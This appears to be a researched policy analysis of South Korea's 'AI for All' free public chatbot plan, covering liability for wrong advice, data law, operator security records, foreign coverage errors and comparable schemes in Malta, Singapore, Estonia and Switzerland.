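Safety also gets a small share of public money. On 6 October Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, cited ministry figures showing that the government planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The comparison exaggerates the neglect somewhat, since GPUs are expensive and safety research mostly needs people. It also doesn't show what the three operators spend on safety. But 30 billion won is only about an eighth of the 2027 budget for AI for All, and it has to cover all the ministry's AI safety work.

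### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Kim Jang-gyeom, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, raised this question on 23 October during the National Assembly's annual audit of the government. He gave the example of an older person who gets wrong advice from AI for All about claiming the basic pension. Because several companies and models are involved in each answer, Kim thought it was unclear who would be responsible. He also cited a review by the Assembly's research service, which found that the state could hardly compensate users directly. Kim said the name "AI for All" may lead people to expect such compensation (서 and 안, 2026, *"모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*).

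Bae replied that every service has an operator, however many models it uses, and promised to make clear which company is responsible for what. Kim asked him to submit a plan to the Assembly.

The ministry had taken much the same position in July. When someone at the tender briefing asked who would answer for leaks or errors, ministry official Lee Jong-geun said the operators store and manage the data and bear the responsibility, 안 reports. He added that the government would watch closely how they used the data. His reply is clear about leaks but less clear about wrong answers from the chatbot, which may involve no misuse of data.

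Bae's promise does not address a practical problem for users. If SK Telecom's service gives wrong advice using Upstage's model and an outdated government database, the user cannot tell which of the three caused the mistake. The simplest solution would be for the operator to compensate the user, then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An agreement among the companies does not guarantee this, and operators could still try to limit what they owe through their terms of use.

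Park Tae-woong, who chairs a subcommittee on public-sector AI at the National AI Strategy Committee, has proposed a similar rule for payments. If an agent goes beyond a user's explicit instructions, he wants its provider and the payment company to bear the first responsibility. In his view, a company should not escape liability just by telling users they are dealing with an AI or having them press a confirmation button. He also wants users to be able to stop an agent at once and investigators to have records that let them trace what it did. Cho warned that when nobody is clearly responsible, the user ends up bearing the loss.

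These proposals work better for unauthorised payments than for bad advice, because a payment leaves a record and has an exact value. Someone who never applied for a pension because a chatbot said they did not qualify would have to prove what it said and what they lost. Operators could make this much easier by letting users save a dated copy of any advice about benefits.

### What the law requires

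The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces. AI for All should easily meet both requirements. The Act sets further requirements for "high-impact" AI, including risk management, human supervision and, where technically possible, explanations of results. This category covers certain uses in health care and public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for public services.

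An agent that only prepares an application may fall outside this category, because an official still makes the decision. The case for stricter treatment would be much stronger if agencies began accepting the agent's eligibility check without examining it. The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

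The Act also has safety rules for the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Upstage's Solar Open 2 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token. The rules address the dangers of very powerful models, but a much smaller model can easily make mistakes such as sending a pension application to the wrong office. The ministry is considering an amendment that would define agents in law and set rules for them, but the amendment will not come in time for the launch.

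The Personal Information Protection Act matters more for now. It requires separate consent for health data in most cases. It also bars companies from handling resident registration numbers, the national ID numbers that appear on many official forms, even with the user's consent, unless another law specifically allows it. An operator therefore needs a legal basis as well as a technical connection for its agent to complete every box on such a form. Since 2024, people have also been able to ask for an explanation of some fully automated decisions that use their personal data.

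After a leak, the Act makes the company prove that it was not at fault, and victims can claim up to 3 million won each without proving the exact damage. Neither rule helps people who receive bad advice. South Korean law therefore protects AI for All users better against data leaks than against wrong answers, even though wrong answers are likely to be far more common.

### May the operators train on conversations?

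Lee Jong-geun said people's data could be used with their consent or after identifying details were removed. He did not distinguish between fixing a faulty menu and training a model, so operators can probably train on conversations under the same conditions.

The government hopes that use of the services will produce valuable data. Bae told the cabinet that he wanted citizens to be producers of data and content, not just users. President Lee's proposed data dividend is based on the same hope.

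Making a conversation anonymous is much harder than removing the names. Someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a daughter's job may be recognisable without a name. The privacy law lets companies use pseudonymised data without consent for research, which can include commercial research. In pseudonymised data, codes or other substitutes replace the identifying details. Companies may therefore still use some data in this form from users who refuse consent.

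Consent also means little if people cannot use the free service without giving it. The ministry could require operators to make training on conversations optional and off by default, and to exclude conversations about health and benefits altogether. A data dividend would complicate this, because people who need the money would have a stronger reason to agree.

Many organisations may handle the data. 정 reports that Kakao alone has 34 companies and institutions in its consortium and the alliance around it. An operator can run another company's open model on its own machines without sending that company any conversations, but a partner that provides bookings or medical services needs at least some of the user's details.

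### The operators' record on data

All three operators have had serious data breaches or security weaknesses in recent years. In 2025 hackers stole SIM card data belonging to about 23 million SK Telecom customers, and the privacy regulator fined the company roughly 135 billion won. The same year, criminals used illegal miniature base stations to charge payments to hundreds of KT customers. In 2024 the regulator fined Kakao 15 billion won after data about users of its open chat rooms leaked.

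None of these cases involved AI for All. The KT case is the most relevant to agents because the attackers bypassed checks that relied on the customer's phone. SK Telecom and Kakao also plan to use phones or messaging accounts to identify people, so an operator should not treat possession of a phone number as proof that its owner has approved a payment.

LG Uplus, the main partner in Kakao's consortium, faced questions at the audit on 6 October. The company reportedly reinstalled a server's operating system after the Korea Internet & Security Agency warned it of signs of a break-in, which led to allegations that it had covered up the incident. Bae said he would ask LG Uplus to let customers cancel without a fee if investigators found that it had deliberately destroyed evidence (안 and 서, 2026, *독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"⋯해킹 사태에는 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"*).

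The hearing did not link this incident to AI for All, and the allegation was still unproven. But LG Uplus is to help run the AI models and GPUs for Kakao's service, so its security matters to users who may think they are dealing only with KakaoTalk. Since 1 October, the government has been able to inspect a company on site if investigators notice signs of hacking, even if the company has not reported a breach.

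## How other countries received the plan, and what they do instead

Foreign news agencies first presented AI for All as an attempt to depend less on American companies. The French agency AFP stated this aim in the opening sentence of its 21 July 2026 report, carried by The Express Tribune.

By early September, after the ministry had chosen the operators, the emphasis had changed. *Can AI be a public utility?* (2026), a Korea Times round-up of foreign reactions, reports that The Wall Street Journal called the plan the first major state-led effort to treat generative AI as a public utility. The Korea Times noted that Koreans had mostly discussed the technology, the cost and the effect on the country's AI industry. A Reddit post about the plan received more than 13,000 upvotes, though many commenters doubted that unlimited access could last, or worried about privacy. Foreign officials hardly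 appear in this coverage, which mostly quotes investors, policy experts and technology company employees.

### Utility, industrial policy or experiment

Luis Felipe Gutman, a venture capitalist quoted by The Korea Times, wrote that South Korea "just made AI a public utility, like water and electricity". The comparison is loose, because Koreans pay for water and electricity by the amount they use, while the operators must provide the basic chatbot free and without a limit.

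AI companies also describe AI as a utility. When it announced a deal with Malta in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was turning intelligence into "a global utility". The idea suits a company that sells AI, because governments that accept it may become very large customers. South Korea accepts much of the idea but reserves most of the business for Korean developers.

Pranab Baruah, an AI policy expert also quoted by The Korea Times, called the plan "essentially an industrial policy" and pointed to the quota for Korean models. In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, Henry Haggard (2026) of the Korea Economic Institute, a think tank in Washington, calls AI for All Seoul's most ambitious industrial policy bet in a generation. That is hard to reconcile with the budget, since the programme would receive less than 3% of the ministry's AI spending in 2027. The description fits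 Lee's AI policy as a whole, including the chips and data centres, much better than the chatbot alone. Haggard's institute distributes the article on behalf of a research institute funded by the South Korean government, so it is not an entirely outside view, although he writes that the opinions are his own.

More usefully, Haggard argues that a government can decide to select operators and supply GPUs, but whether people gain from access depends on what AI does to their work and to the decisions others make about them. South Korea has an AI Safety Institute to study such effects. The government's 2027 budget proposal would double the money for developing AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won ($10 million), about a sixteenth of the proposed budget for AI for All. Haggard wants the institute to get more money and work more closely with its American counterparts.

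The most detailed criticism came from Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance technology writer, in TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* (2026). Schwartz supports the principle of access for everyone but calls the plan "a very expensive live experiment rather than a blueprint". The cost per citizen is low, at about 4,800 won ($3) in 2027, but he mainly objects that taxpayers would be paying for an endless race against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

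John Park, an engineer at the start-up AGI, Inc., told Schwartz that governments should instead add AI to services people already use, such as benefit applications, tax help and the government call centre. The cost would then be part of running those services. This is a strong argument for starting with the public-service agent, which Bae also says is his first priority. It addresses the worry about foreign suppliers less well, because a tax assistant would not help much if someone lost access to ChatGPT.

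Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells tools for detecting AI failures, asked who would be accountable for harm when citizens "will not have chosen their provider". But citizens will be able to choose among three operators or use none of them. Kim Jang-gyeom asked Bae much the same question about harm in the National Assembly in October.

Schwartz also reports that the ministry expects the operators to develop ways to earn money, and that one example it gave was using prompt data, meaning what people type into the services. A person who describes a debt or a disability to find a benefit would have good reason to object. Park wants governments to keep such information separate from advertising and model training, and to let people use essential services without agreeing to any other use of their data.

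President Lee sees the data mainly as something to protect from foreigners. At the December cabinet meeting he cited a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos and said, "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). At the same meeting Bae said the service would detect where users are and offer them relevant services. Even if the data stays in Korea, there is still the question of how much of it the Korean companies should collect.

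### What the coverage got wrong

Several reports described the plan as though it were already a service. PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026) appeared on 29 July, when companies were still preparing their bids. TechRadar reported in a September headline that South Korea was starting to test free AI "for the public", but the beta began on 16 October and was open only to selected people.

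Others described one chatbot built or run by the state. In late August a technology site said citizens would get access to "the national AI chatbot" (Alexandrova (2026), in *South Korea will provide every citizen with their own AI*), and in December Reuters still described a single "government-led" service. The government is partly to blame, because its own English summary, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, described AI for All as a service that the ministry would run. The difference matters because users will have to choose a company and trust it with their data.

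PYMNTS also misreported the quota, saying that half of users' queries would have to go through an operator's own model. A week earlier, the ministry had told bidders that it would probably count output tokens, and that companies without a model could use other Korean ones. Haggard wrote that Lee set the plan in motion at a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, but the free service had been among Lee's election pledges a year earlier. AFP reported that the AI Basic Act took effect on 21 July, but it had been in force since January.

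TechSpot's doubtful figure for paying users could mislead readers more seriously. At the end of August it reported that a quarter of South Koreans pay for AI, citing an unnamed government survey, and compared this with about 2% of Americans in a PNC Bank survey. That would make Koreans about twelve times as likely to pay, but the count in the bidding documents puts their share at about 3.5%, less than twice the American share.

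### Is South Korea the first in the G20?

Two days after the tender opened, The Next Web wrote that South Korea would become the first G20 member to provide AI as a public service to everyone living there, and that no other G20 government had tried anything similar. PYMNTS repeated the first claim two weeks later. Neither compared South Korea with any other G20 member.

Whether South Korea is first, as claimed, depends on what kind of service counts. Britain, also in the G20, launched GOV.UK Chat in its government app in May 2026, according to TechRadar. People can ask it questions about government information in ordinary language. A G20 country therefore already had a free public AI service, though one that answers a much narrower range of questions than ChatGPT.

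Free general-purpose chatbots already exist in other G20 countries. In China, DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offer chatbots that run on their own models. In India, the mobile carrier Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an American AI search service, in July 2025. Its competitor Jio followed that autumn with 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan. But these are commercial offers that the companies can change or withdraw, and no government promised them to the population.

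South Korea's plan combines a general-purpose chatbot for everyone, no usage limit, state support and mostly domestic models. No other G20 government is known to have promised all four. The claim is probably right about the combination, but it was premature in July and will remain so until the services open. Even then, "everyone" may not include foreign residents, because the government has not made clear whether they qualify.

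### Malta buys subscriptions

Two months before the Korean tender, Malta, which is not a G20 member, made its own claim to be first. Its programme is also called AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd in Maltese). Anyone aged 14 or over who completes an online course of about two hours receives a free year of either ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid plan, or Microsoft 365 Personal with its Copilot assistant, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). The University of Malta developed the course, which is available in Maltese or English and covers everyday uses of AI, protecting personal data and spotting unreliable answers.

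Participants need an eID, Malta's electronic identity account. The free licence ends after 12 months, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which runs the scheme, has no obligation to renew it or pay for more, according to its *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*. The scheme also gives OpenAI a year-long free trial with a government's recommendation, since anyone who has come to rely on ChatGPT Plus will have to pay or go back to the free version when the licence ends.

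Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament that more than 29,000 people had started the three required modules in the first seven weeks and 15,839 had finished them, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By 3 November about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Completions had dropped from about 2,300 a week to fewer than 1,000, which suggests that the keenest people came first.

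Malta has about 574,000 people (Quartz, 2026), so roughly 6% of the population had finished in under six months. The same share of South Korea would be about 3 million people, compared with the 15 million monthly users that the three operators together hope to have by the end of 2026. These numbers measure different things, because a Maltese participant has spent two hours learning about AI, while a Korean monthly user may have opened a chat once. Neither the July nor the November figures show how many participants were new to AI, or how many still used their subscription a month later.

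The price Malta pays is secret. Schembri refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Darren Carabott, the opposition member who had asked for it, read it in confidence. At the usual US price of $20 a month, a year of ChatGPT Plus for 32,000 people would cost almost $8 million, though Malta presumably pays less. A year for 15 million Koreans at that price would cost $3.6 billion, about 20 times the 2027 budget for AI for All. Even with a very large discount, South Korea could not afford to do the same for as many people as it wants to reach.

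### Singapore rewards training

Singapore also requires people to take a course first. In March its manpower minister, Tan See Leng, announced that the government would provide six months of free access to premium AI tools for people who take selected AI courses, The Star reported in *Singaporeans to receive free premium AI subscriptions from second half of 2026* (2026). Only citizens aged 18 and over qualify, and they must finish their course on or after 16 September 2026, according to Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*.

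It is too early for results from Singapore, where the first free periods will run until at least March 2027. But its government has a better plan for measuring them than South Korea has announced. The Ministry of Manpower intends to track how many people take up the offer, how they use the tools, whether they continue after the six months, and how their attitudes to AI change. The last two measures would help show whether the scheme had changed anyone's habits, which can't be determined from a count of monthly users.

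| | South Korea | Malta | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government and operators | Government, on undisclosed terms | Government |
| Whose AI | At least 80% Korean models | OpenAI or Microsoft | Selected premium tools |
| Who qualifies | Every citizen | People aged 14 and over with an eID who finish a course | Citizens aged 18 and over who take an eligible course |
| Usage limit | None on basic functions | Those of the paid plan | Those of the paid plan |
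| How long | Government support until the end of 2030 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Known results | None before launch | About 32,000 finished the course by November | None yet |

Malta and Singapore teach people something about AI, then give them immediate access to well-known products. They don't build a domestic alternative, and the supplier can still raise its prices or withdraw. Requiring a course also excludes people who lack the time or confidence to take it, who often have the most to gain. South Korea doesn't require a course, but it also doesn't ensure that anyone learns how to check an answer. It could fairly easily add a short optional course to each service.

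In July, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the population, and most people in that age group will not get one.

### Schools and public models

Estonia concentrates on schools. Its AI Leap programme, funded by the state and private donors, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and their teachers, using a version of ChatGPT for education. Teachers can show pupils how to question an answer, which a free app cannot do. The programme does not help people outside schools, such as pensioners who have never used AI.

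Switzerland has paid for a model rather than a service. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training methods and training data anyone can examine. Outsiders can therefore check its independence far more thoroughly than the South Korean ministry can check its contestants by reading their technical reports. Nobody can take Apertus away from the Swiss, and companies or public offices can build on it. But most citizens cannot run a model with 70 billion parameters at home, and Switzerland has not promised to run it for them free and without limits. Apertus is therefore closer to South Korea's national foundation model project than to AI for All.

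### Has anyone copied it?

No government appears to have said it will copy the Korean plan. Kairinos predicted that others would be watching but named no country. Schwartz advised governments to "copy the principle before they copy the product".

Few countries could copy the whole plan. Before South Korea opened the tender, several of its companies had their own large models, and its telephone and messaging companies already reached almost everyone. A country without such models could still offer a free chatbot, but it would have to buy the AI from abroad or run an open model, probably a Chinese one. South Korea takes over the G20 presidency in 2028, which will give Lee a good opportunity to recommend the plan to larger countries. When the presidency begins, about a year of results should be available.
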